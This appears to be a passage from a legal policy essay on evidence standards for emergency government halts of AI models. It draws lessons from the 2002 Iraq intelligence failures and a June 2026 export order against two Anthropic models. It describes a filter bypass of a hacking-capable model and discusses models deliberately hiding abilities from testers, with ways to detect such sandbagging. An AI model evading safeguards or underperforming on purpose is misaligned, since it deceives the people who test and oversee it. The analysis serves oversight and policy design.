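Confirmation has to support the accusation itself. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found someone there who matched the description and searched him. The U.S. Supreme Court held the search unlawful, even though he did have a gun, because accurately describing a person's appearance does not show that the caller knows about hidden crimes. Likewise, confirming that the manager exists and runs that team would add almost no support for the accusation, since many people could know that.

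A message is stronger evidence if it includes a detail that only a person who had tested the model would know. Suppose the engineer mentions an odd mistake that the model makes before it reaches the right answer, and the same mistake appears in the testers' unpublished record. The official might judge such a message ten times as likely if the ability is real as if it is not, which would raise the estimate that the ability is real from 30 to about 81 percent. Without that detail, the official might judge the message only three times as likely, and the estimate would rise to 56 percent. If the writer could have seen the testers' record, the detail might have come from there, so it would not strengthen the message.

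The closed ticket would show that the company knew of the result, but not that the result was correct. The manager may have closed it to hide an inconvenient finding, or because a second team could not reproduce the result. The official should ask for the ticket and everything attached to it.

In *J.L.* the Court left open whether police could act on a less reliable tip about a bomb. An official facing a possible mass-casualty weapon would naturally cite that passage. The passage, like the law on emergency entry into homes, supports a short halt better than a long one.

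An official has less reason to trust a report if its source is anonymous. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the Court gave more weight to an emergency call partly because the authorities can trace such calls, so a false caller takes a risk. Ideally, the official would know who the engineer is but the company would not. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially. But it would require the government to review developers' reports and not the public's, and weapons advice obtained in a test would not count as a critical safety incident.

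### Protection for insiders

Engineers are more likely to give their names and answer an official's questions if the company cannot punish them for it. SB 53 forbids a developer to retaliate against an employee who tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger. In a lawsuit, the employee must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the disclosure contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

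SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Monday's engineers may have been working on something else when they noticed the advice. California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported a violation of the law, but a dangerous result is not obviously a violation. Extending SB 53's protection to everyone who works on a model would remove the doubt.

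The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower clause. Its limits on state law cover disclosures and incident reports "by a developer", so California's rule for employees would probably survive. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in May 2025, would protect people nationwide who report AI security flaws and violations. Its House sponsors included Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who later sponsored the two halt bills. Combining that proposal with either halt power would make sense, because an official with two days to decide needs witnesses who can speak immediately.

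### The incentive not to know

If a report can lead to a halt, a developer has a reason to avoid learning anything reportable. It might skip the most revealing tests, keep them informal, or tell staff to call rather than write. Arnold and Llerena point out that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments, without minimum requirements for those assessments, rewards companies for doing them badly or not at all.

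Aviation deals with a similar problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and others have been able to send confidential accounts of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally cannot use these reports to punish anyone, except when they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the regulator learns of it some other way. NASA also sends out alerts about hazards that need attention, so a hazard can be fixed while the person who reported it stays protected.

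The AI Incident Reporting Act makes a similar distinction. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit or administrative proceeding, and governments could not use the information to regulate the developer. An exception lets agencies use it to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to public safety. A halt seems to fit the exception, but it is also a form of regulation, and the developer would object if the Secretary relied on the report at the hearing. Congress should state that the exception covers emergency orders and the hearings that follow. Otherwise the Secretary might be able to halt a model because of a report but not use the report to defend the order.

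A pilot who reports a mistake risks a suspended licence, and immunity removes most of that fear. But an AI company most fears being ordered to halt, and no government could sensibly promise to ignore a warning of mass casualties. Protection from fines and lawsuits will therefore encourage reports of past accidents more than reports of a dangerous model that is about to go on sale.

Under section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that obtains information reasonably supporting the conclusion that a chemical presents a "substantial risk" of injury must inform the EPA immediately. The wording suits AI well because it applies to evidence of danger before anyone is hurt, but companies have not always reported what they knew. DuPont learned in 1981 that a chemical used to make Teflon had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby, and did not tell the agency. The EPA reached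 a $16.5 million settlement with the company in 2005. In the early 1990s, when the EPA offered to limit penalties for companies that searched their files for unreported studies, companies handed over thousands of them.

That response suggests that reduced penalties can bring out evidence that already exists. Because they cannot supply results from tests nobody ran, a duty to report should come with a duty to test. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could order a very large developer to obtain an extra assessment at any time, which partly meets this need. A drafter could also require developers to run a minimum set of tests before each release and keep the raw results.

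Companies also have their own reasons to keep testing. They cannot improve a model's programming or sell it to hospitals without knowing what it can do, and many of the same tests reveal how dangerous it is. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* shows that at least one large developer has asked for stronger rules since the July attack. A company could more easily stop writing things down than stop testing. Its engineers would still remember what they saw, so rules that protect them become more valuable as the company keeps fewer records.

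## Intelligence assessments and the 2002 Iraq estimate

Developers and their engineers can describe only what they have seen. For dangers they haven't seen, the official depends on intelligence agencies, which collect information in secret and write assessments of what it probably means.

An agency might learn that a terrorist group plans to use a model to help build a weapon, or that spies have copied a model's weights. After such a theft, a halt could stop the developer from training a more capable model on the same badly guarded servers, though it would not recover the stolen copy. An agency might also report that a foreign laboratory, or a company working in secret, is close to building a dangerous system.

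An American order would have little force over a laboratory abroad. A report about a foreign laboratory would therefore serve mainly as an argument against halting an American model, on the grounds that a less careful rival might take the lead.

The estimate of Iraq's arsenal that US agencies issued in October 2002, five months before the invasion, is the best-documented failure of intelligence about hidden weapons.

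### An estimate written in three weeks

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint written judgment of the US intelligence agencies. In September 2002, while Congress debated military action, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on Iraq's weapons. The committee's later account, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, notes that the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to that subject. They issued this one about three weeks after the request.

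According to the declassified *Key Judgments* (2002), the agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. They thought that it probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents and that it had mobile factories for making biological agents. Most agencies also believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade.

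Searchers found none of this after the invasion. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had apparently destroyed its biological weapons soon afterwards. In July 2004 the Senate committee concluded that the estimate's judgments were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports, according to PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004). Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, published the same month, found that the government's public dossier had not made the limits of the intelligence clear enough. The WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported to President George W. Bush in 2005, and its *Case Study* traces the American errors in the most detail.

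### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. They had exactly the same dimensions as the tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

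The CIA drew confidence from an army centre specialising in conventional weapons, which considered the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The WMD Commission found that the centre's rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

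Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq intended to use them that way. An official could make the same mistake about a foreign laboratory that buys thousands of AI chips, which can train a dangerous model or run an online shop. To judge intent, the official would need to ask whether the purchase fits one purpose better than the other. Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000 centrifuges, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to acquire a bomb had ever run so many.

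The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted the Energy Department's technical view of the tubes and noticed that Iraq had made unusually little effort to keep the purchases secret. It dissented from the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department dissented only about the tubes and still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, based on other evidence that the WMD Commission considered very thin. An Energy Department analyst later admitted that the department had not wanted to say otherwise just before a war.

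The WMD Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' judgments, but the admission suggests that an agency can adjust its position without being asked. The political scientist Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, a commentary on Britain's Chilcot inquiry into the war, believes that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers knew the war was coming whatever they wrote, and largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. An official considering a halt should therefore ask for the agencies' assessment before signalling a decision.

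### Curveball

The claim about mobile factories came mainly from an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and passed on his answers, but would not give American officers direct access to him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of what he said. The agency did nothing to check his honesty, because it regarded that as the analysts' job.

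The analysts found his account detailed and technically plausible, so the estimate described him as "credible". A policymaker would naturally have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy, but a source can give a plausible account and still be lying. For example, Jervis recounts that the British intelligence service MI6 found one source's description of glass containers of poison gas credible, while noting that it closely resembled a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

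There were many warnings about Curveball. The foreign intelligence service had claimed that he spoke no English, but an American who met him in May 2000 found his English excellent and thought he had a hangover. Overhead photographs showed a wall blocking the path that his mobile factories supposedly used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to fool the satellites. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator.

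In December 2002 a CIA officer argued that the supposed confirmation of Curveball's story showed only that he had been to the site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. The U.S. Supreme Court had relied on the same distinction in *Florida v. J.L.*, a case about an anonymous call reporting a gun. The analysts who disagreed with the officer prevailed. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about the doubts before he repeated Curveball's claims to the United Nations in February 2003, and the CIA did not withdraw the reports until May 2004.

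### How the errors could recur with AI

An official can overestimate the evidence by counting one source several times. The estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources, but besides Curveball there were only three, and each provided one report. One of the three was a known fabricator whose report stayed in use because nobody had recalled it, and another later retracted his story. In the earlier example of the anonymous engineer, a message without inside detail raised the official's estimate from 30 to 56 percent. Three independent messages of that strength would raise it from 30 to 92 percent, but three from the same person should leave it near 56 percent. A single leaked test result could easily reach the official through a journalist, a think tank and two allied governments, and look like four pieces of evidence.

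The WMD Commission uses the term "layering" for building one assumption on another. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. They changed their minds because of Curveball's fabricated reports about biological weapons, reasoning that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

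One agency might think it 70 percent likely that thieves have copied an AI model's weights. A second agency might treat the theft as a fact and report an 80 percent chance that a terrorist group will obtain the weights. If the group has no other way to get them, the probability is actually 56 percent. Dhami (2018) warns that uncertainty can compound in this way when agencies communicate it poorly and rely on each other's earlier reports.

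More monitoring can be mistaken for more activity. The United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who were unaware of this thought the additional pictures showed additional activity. Similarly, a government that doubles its monitoring of AI models will probably record more incidents even if the models behave no worse.

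**Failing to authenticate documents.** Reports that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger came from forged papers. One of them mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The State Department's intelligence bureau voiced serious doubts in October 2002, but the CIA did not properly examine the papers until the following year. International nuclear inspectors identified the forgery as soon as they reviewed them. Anyone can now use AI to produce a convincing internal email or activity log, so an official should try to obtain such records from the system that created them.

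The 2002 estimate sorted its judgments into high, moderate and low confidence but did not define the terms, according to NIU (2024), a paper from the government's National Intelligence University. A reader could not tell whether "high confidence" meant that the agencies had good sources or that the analysts all agreed. An agency that reports "high confidence" that an AI model is dangerous should have to say which it means.

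The secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), dropped "We judge that" and so presented a judgement as fact. The Australian Parliament's *Appendix F* marks the words missing from the public version. The public version did mention that some specialists thought the aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, but not that the doubters included the Energy Department. Even in the secret text, the agencies admitted only on page 13 that they knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than before the 1991 Gulf War, after twice stating that Iraq was rebuilding it.

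### When a clean test suggests hiding

UN inspectors never found the mobile factories. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA cited the inspectors' "years of fruitless searches" as an indication that the factories were well hidden. The estimate listed among its high-confidence judgments that the agencies were failing to detect parts of Iraq's programmes. Under this theory, a failed search counted as evidence that Iraq had the factories, just as a successful one would have.

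An official could reason about an AI model in the same way, ordering a halt if testers find a dangerous ability. If they find none, the official could conclude that the model is hiding one and order a halt anyway.

The earlier example of capability testing shows why this is a mistake. The model had a 5 percent chance of having the dangerous ability, and a model without it got a clean result 90 percent of the time. Even if every model with the ability hid it perfectly, a clean result would raise that chance to only 5.5 percent. If such models failed to hide it more than 10 percent of the time, a clean result would lower the chance. As long as models without the ability usually pass, a clean result can't be strong evidence of hiding.

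However, suspected concealment can be a good reason to ignore a clean result. In November 1990 US agencies had detected no organised nuclear programme in Iraq, and concluded that the country was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer to having one. Analysts learned from this to give little weight to later searches that found nothing, but they were wrong to count those searches as evidence that Iraq had weapons. Likewise, if a model has deceived testers before, the official can disregard its latest clean result and rely on the other evidence.

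The official needs separate evidence to conclude that a model is hiding an ability. Suppose a model answers only 8 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly. A model that guessed would get about 25 right, and would score 8 or lower in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts. Unless the answer key is wrong, the model probably recognises the correct answers and avoids them. A score that rises sharply when the model has less reason to think it is being tested would also be evidence of hiding, provided the questions are equally hard.

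Testers can guard against circular reasoning by writing down beforehand which result would make them less worried. The CIA's nuclear analysts could not have passed this check. They told the WMD Commission that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme.

American policy required Iraq to prove that it had disarmed, but the WMD Commission thought the analysts should not have applied that burden of proof in their own assessments. Similarly, a legislature may decide that an AI developer loses if the evidence is insufficient, but the agencies should still report how likely the danger is.

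### A reasonable conclusion and too much certainty

In his 2010 book *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis argued that the agencies had reached a reasonable conclusion about Iraq's weapons but held it with far too much certainty. Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden its programmes and obstructed inspectors, so it was sensible to suspect that it was still hiding something. The WMD Commission also accepted this suspicion as a starting point, but criticised the agencies for letting it become a presumption. On this view, better analysis would probably have led the agencies to write that Iraq "probably has" banned weapons instead of "has", but would not have revealed the truth.

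This defence is partly persuasive, because knowing the outcome affects how everyone judges the process. As Jervis points out, few people would have minded the overconfidence if the weapons had been found. The defence is stronger for the suspicion of chemical weapons than for the tubes, because the agencies could have checked the rocket's dimensions at the time.

The difference between "has" and "probably has" would matter a great deal under a halt statute with stages. "Probably has, on thin evidence" could justify a short halt for further tests, but not a long one. In Iraq, the equivalent of a short halt was letting the inspectors, who had returned in late 2002, keep working. Jervis finds it puzzling that neither the British nor the American agencies revised their estimates in the last month before the war, when Iraq was finally cooperating and the inspectors were still finding no weapons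 programmes.

He also believes that more inspections could never have proved conclusively that Iraq had disarmed. Testing an AI model has the same limit, so a statute should specify how much testing is enough to end a halt. Otherwise an official could extend the halt indefinitely by repeatedly asking for more tests.

### Warnings that officials missed

Demanding more certainty can also be dangerous. In August 2001 immigration agents working with the FBI in Minnesota detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors. Local agents wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought they lacked the evidence for a warrant. The FBI obtained one only after the attacks of September 11. Moussaoui later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. Nobody knows whether an earlier search would have exposed the plot, but it would have done little harm.

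Other warnings that summer were scattered among agencies that did not share them. The WMD Commission contrasts this with Iraq, where most analysts knew what their colleagues thought and agreed. An AI law has to guard against both problems. It should bring reports from the developer, the testers and the intelligence agencies to one official and stop those agencies from settling on a single view too early.

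Analysts can also underestimate a threat because someone else has not reacted to it. Jervis's *Failing to See That the Shah Was in Danger* examines why the CIA did not foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979. Analysts assumed that the Shah would use force effectively if he thought he was losing control, so his restraint made the threat look smaller than it was. An official makes the same assumption by reasoning that a developer would have withdrawn its model if it were dangerous.

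### Directive 203

Congress responded to both failures with a 2004 law that required checks on the quality of intelligence analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, sets the standards. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, gives each expression of probability a percentage range. The last column of the table adds the highest standard of proof that an official would meet if they were that sure of a fact, again taking clear and convincing evidence as 75 percent.

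| Directive's term | Probability | Standard of proof met |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | None |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | None |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Reasonable suspicion, perhaps reasonable belief |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Preponderance, if above 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Preponderance, or clear and convincing from 75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Clear and convincing |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Clear and convincing |

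The Directive's terms do not match the legal standards. "Likely" can describe a fact that barely meets the preponderance standard or one proved by clear and convincing evidence. The terms can also mislead when they describe the danger itself. After a day of calls, the official with Monday's test report puts the chance of disaster at 16 percent. An intelligence analyst would have to call that "very unlikely", although it would meet a 10 percent trigger for a halt. A halt statute should therefore require numerical probabilities.

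The Directive also separates likelihood, the chance that something is true or will happen, from confidence, which describes how good the basis for that judgment is. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. For example, an analyst might estimate a 40 percent chance that a foreign laboratory has stolen a model's weights. If the only evidence is one intercepted message, confidence is low, and a single new report could change the estimate greatly.

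Several other requirements address the errors of 2002. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, state the assumptions their argument depends on, and assess plausible alternative explanations. The agencies must also tell the reader about significant disagreements.

### Clauses for a halt statute

The Directive binds intelligence agencies, but not a Secretary of Commerce who uses their work in a finding. The safeguards could therefore disappear between the assessment and the finding, just as the caveats disappeared between the secret estimate and the public one. A legislature could prevent this with seven clauses:

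1. *Sources.* For each essential fact, the Secretary shall state how many original sources support it and whether any government officer has questioned them directly.
2. *Probability.* The Secretary shall state the probability of harm as a number or range, and describe the quality of the evidence separately.
3. *Assumptions.* The Secretary shall identify any assumption without which the finding would fail, including any decision to assume the worst.
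4. *Alternatives.* The Secretary shall state the most plausible harmless explanation and the evidence for it.
5. *Clean tests.* A failure to detect an ability is not, by itself, evidence that a model is hiding it.
6. *Dissent.* An agency that disagrees may attach its reasons, and the Secretary shall answer them. Any public version shall disclose the disagreement.
7. *Withdrawn sources.* An agency that comes to doubt a source shall tell the Secretary within 24 hours, and the Secretary shall decide within three days whether the finding still stands.

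The clause on sources would have shown how heavily the judgment about biological weapons depended on Curveball. The clause on withdrawn sources would have required someone to reconsider that judgment when doubts about him grew. The reference to assuming the worst is also based on the Iraq case. Analysts told the WMD Commission that they had leaned towards worst-case assumptions because American troops would soon face whatever weapons Iraq had. That was defensible, but they did not tell their readers they were doing it.

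An official with two days could meet these requirements in a few pages, since a careful person would already have considered most of what they cover. The dissent clause is the hardest to accept, because a published disagreement gives the developer an argument to use at its hearing and the details may expose a secret source. The Secretary could withhold those details and still disclose which agency disagreed and about what.

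### Evidence that such rules work

Showing that these rules address the errors of 2002 is much easier than showing that they make judgments more accurate. The NIU paper, which covers developments up to April 2019, found that years of revised guidance had not ended the confusion over confidence levels. Agencies defined the levels differently, and analysts appeared to choose "moderate" by default. The confusion arises partly because some factors, such as source quality, affect both likelihood and confidence.

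Analysts may also ignore the rules. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who had written and edited thousands of assessments estimates that only a tiny percentage used the Directive's framework. This is one person's impression, but it fits an older pattern. According to a history published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began putting percentages in two of its main publications in January 1976 but later abandoned the experiment. The government also cannot easily measure whether compliance helps. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) questions whether the scale that evaluators use to grade assessments against the Directive is reliable or valid.

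The evidence for practice with numbers is better. In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, less than an hour of training in probability made volunteers' forecasts of world events roughly 10 percent more accurate. But those volunteers answered questions whose answers were soon known, so they could learn from their mistakes. Officials who forecast AI catastrophes would get such feedback only if a catastrophe occurred.

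They could get it on smaller questions, such as whether a second laboratory will reproduce a test result or whether users will defeat a new safeguard within a month. A statute could require the agencies to record numerical forecasts on such questions and publish how accurate they were. When an agency later reported a 40 percent chance that a model was dangerous, the Secretary would at least know how often its earlier 40 percent forecasts had come true.

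## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On June 12, 2026, the US government limited the release of a frontier model for the first time, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The Commerce Department said it feared that foreign military intelligence would use two of Anthropic's models, but it published no intelligence assessment, test results or reasons. Enough information has since become public to consider which standards of proof the government could have met.

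### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations that defend important computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters to block dangerous hacking requests. A way past those filters (a bypass or jailbreak) might give anyone the abilities Anthropic had reserved for vetted users.

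Researchers at Amazon found a bypass within days and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The company did not do so.

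At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models from everyone.

The government restored access in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, which suggests that officials cared at least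 as much about who could use the model as about what it could do.

### A power that needs no published finding

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Officials can send one under the regulation from BIS, the department's export-control bureau, if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

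The regulation sets no probability or standard of proof, and it does not require officials to publish a finding. "Unacceptable" is even vaguer than the FRONTIER Act's "material", because it describes the official's attitude to a risk rather than its size. A company that applies for a licence then faces a "presumption of denial". The export-control statute, as published on govinfo, also exempts most decisions of this kind from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. One of the bills since introduced in Congress would make its own procedure the only way to impose a halt.

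The letter also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, which the department had never used, according to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Using that power may require more procedural steps. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public-notice steps in the same section of the statute.

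News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, while Dawn reported that he feared use by foreign military intelligence. Both accounts can be right, because the letter stated the conclusion that the regulation requires without giving the facts behind it. In *Illinois v. Gates*, the Supreme Court considered that kind of bare assertion insufficient even for a search warrant.

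Lawyers agreed that the order's worldwide reach was new, but disagreed about whether it was lawful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an article for Lawfare, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework "facially plausible" and the facts murky. He suggested that a model's answers about cyberattacks might count as controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, replied that the letter covered the models and not particular answers. It argued that a user who sends a prompt and reads the response never receives the model's weights or code, so the company has probably exported nothing.

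The sceptics have the better argument on whether existing export controls cover remote access to AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions from 2009 to 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as outside those controls. The House also passed a bill in January to bring remote access under the controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had the power. Stronger evidence of danger would not have given the department that power.

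The commentators also disagreed about the facts. Mayer Brown, a law firm, thought the finding of risk had "a factual basis in public record" because of the models' reported hacking abilities. This point shows that foreign spies would want the model, but not that they could get past the filters on Fable 5. The Harvard essay objected that the letter never identified a military intelligence use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* urged the department to end speculation by describing the threat publicly.

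### What each side said

The government's case came mainly from David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a bypass that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", as Rozenshtein quotes him. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable 5. Sacks said Amodei refused and the government issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reports. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not reached Mythos's level.

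This argument is serious because Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release. A broken filter could therefore have given the public a dangerous tool.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) replied that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, previously known software flaws. It said that other public models could find these flaws without any bypass, and that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of ability. The government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had helped test the filters for thousands of hours before release, and nobody had found a bypass that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

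"Verbal" described only what the government had given Anthropic. By then, the company had also read a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. Perez describes the bypass as previously known, but the fact that the flaws were known does not establish this. Known flaws are also weaker evidence of skill, since the training data may describe them.

Anthropic disclosed on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. The first statement had not mentioned this code, which may be what Sacks meant by a weapon. Anthropic reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. It added that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre considered both the old and new filters extraordinarily strong. Anthropic is the source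 for both its own test results and the researchers' opinion.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it. She is an outside expert, but she got the report from Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Their signatures are weak evidence about the bypass unless they had also read the report.

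The two sides also disagree about the refusal. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, while the company's source described a 1 p.m. call that gave no details of the threat. Declining to withdraw a product within 90 minutes is different from refusing to fix it, and Anthropic did later train a filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. A refusal can show that the government needed to compel the company, but it is not evidence that the model was dangerous.

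### Competing reasons and missing evidence

Officials and press reports gave several other reasons for the order. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). According to another report, a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026) notes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that this account has a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had been alarmed to learn that a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China had access to Mythos.

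Each reason requires different evidence and a different condition for ending the order. A better filter on Fable 5 would address the concern about the bypass, but it would not protect government networks or remove a foreign group that already had access to Mythos. The bypass was also no reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted users, who had deliberately been given access to most of its hacking abilities. A written finding would have required the department to state which danger it was acting on.

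Critics suspected retaliation because the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute that is now in court. The government also intervened in OpenAI's release two weeks later, which is some evidence against retaliation. But it only made a request to OpenAI, while its order to Anthropic threatened criminal penalties.

The government has not published Amazon's report, any tests of its own or any intelligence about Chinese access. The four House members, two of whom later sponsored the halt bills, asked Lutnick on June 18 for the "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied. They also asked who had evaluated the model, whether rival models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the order.

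### Amazon as a witness

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, so a warning that might take Anthropic's best models off the market went against Amazon's interests. That makes the warning more credible only if Amazon expected it to hurt those interests, and Jassy may not have foreseen an export order.

Amazon also sells its own AI models, so it could gain from a competitor's trouble. But Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, which he probably would not have said if he were trying to damage one rival. The breadth of his warning also makes it an awkward basis for an order against Anthropic alone.

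Amazon's motives matter less than an anonymous informant's would, because other people can repeat the demonstration. Its motives are more relevant to what the report may have left out, such as whether the researchers had tried the same tasks on weaker models. The calls from other companies strengthen the evidence only if those companies had found something themselves.

### When rivals have the same ability

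Hoefer distinguishes two theories of control. Under an incremental-risk approach, the test is whether a model lets an adversary do more than existing tools allow. A capability-based approach restricts any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools offer it too. Hoefer sees a serious case for the capability-based approach, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late.

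The argument that rivals can do the same thing is a real answer to the charge that Fable 5 added to the danger. But if the charge is that the ability is dangerous in anyone's hands, the argument is only a complaint of unfairness, and the government could respond by restricting the rivals too.

This was a valid answer in June because the official who spoke to Axios had justified singling out Anthropic by saying that other models were less capable. The stated fear of Chinese military intelligence made the answer stronger. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of those that reproduced the demonstration in Anthropic's tests, and an American export order cannot keep China from using it.

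The answer covers only what Amazon demonstrated, and the government could argue that a bypass that worked for a minor task might work for a major one. An official might start with a 10 percent estimate that the bypass opens the full abilities of Mythos. If the bypass does open them, a result that weaker models cannot produce might appear 95 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if it does not. Seeing that result would raise the estimate to 68 percent. A result that any model can produce might also appear 95 percent of the time if the bypass opens those abilities, but 60 percent of the time if it does not, so seeing it would raise the estimate only to 15 percent. Officials could have learned which kind of result they had by running the same tasks on a few other models before sending the letter.

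### The order under three standards of proof

The table applies the three standards to the public evidence about Fable 5. Secret evidence could change the last two rows.

| Claim | Reasonable belief | Preponderance | Clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass got past some of the filters | Met | Met | Met |
| The bypass opened hacking abilities that rival models lack | Probably met on June 12 | Not met | Not met |
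| Foreign military intelligence would probably exploit it | Doubtful | Not met | Not met |

The dispute is about the second claim. On June 12, officials had a competent, identified source, a demonstration that others could repeat, and Anthropic's warnings about the underlying model. Those are specific grounds for a reasonable belief, and they could have justified a halt of a few days while somebody ran the comparison. But the standard requires the official to state the grounds, and Lutnick did not state them in his letter.

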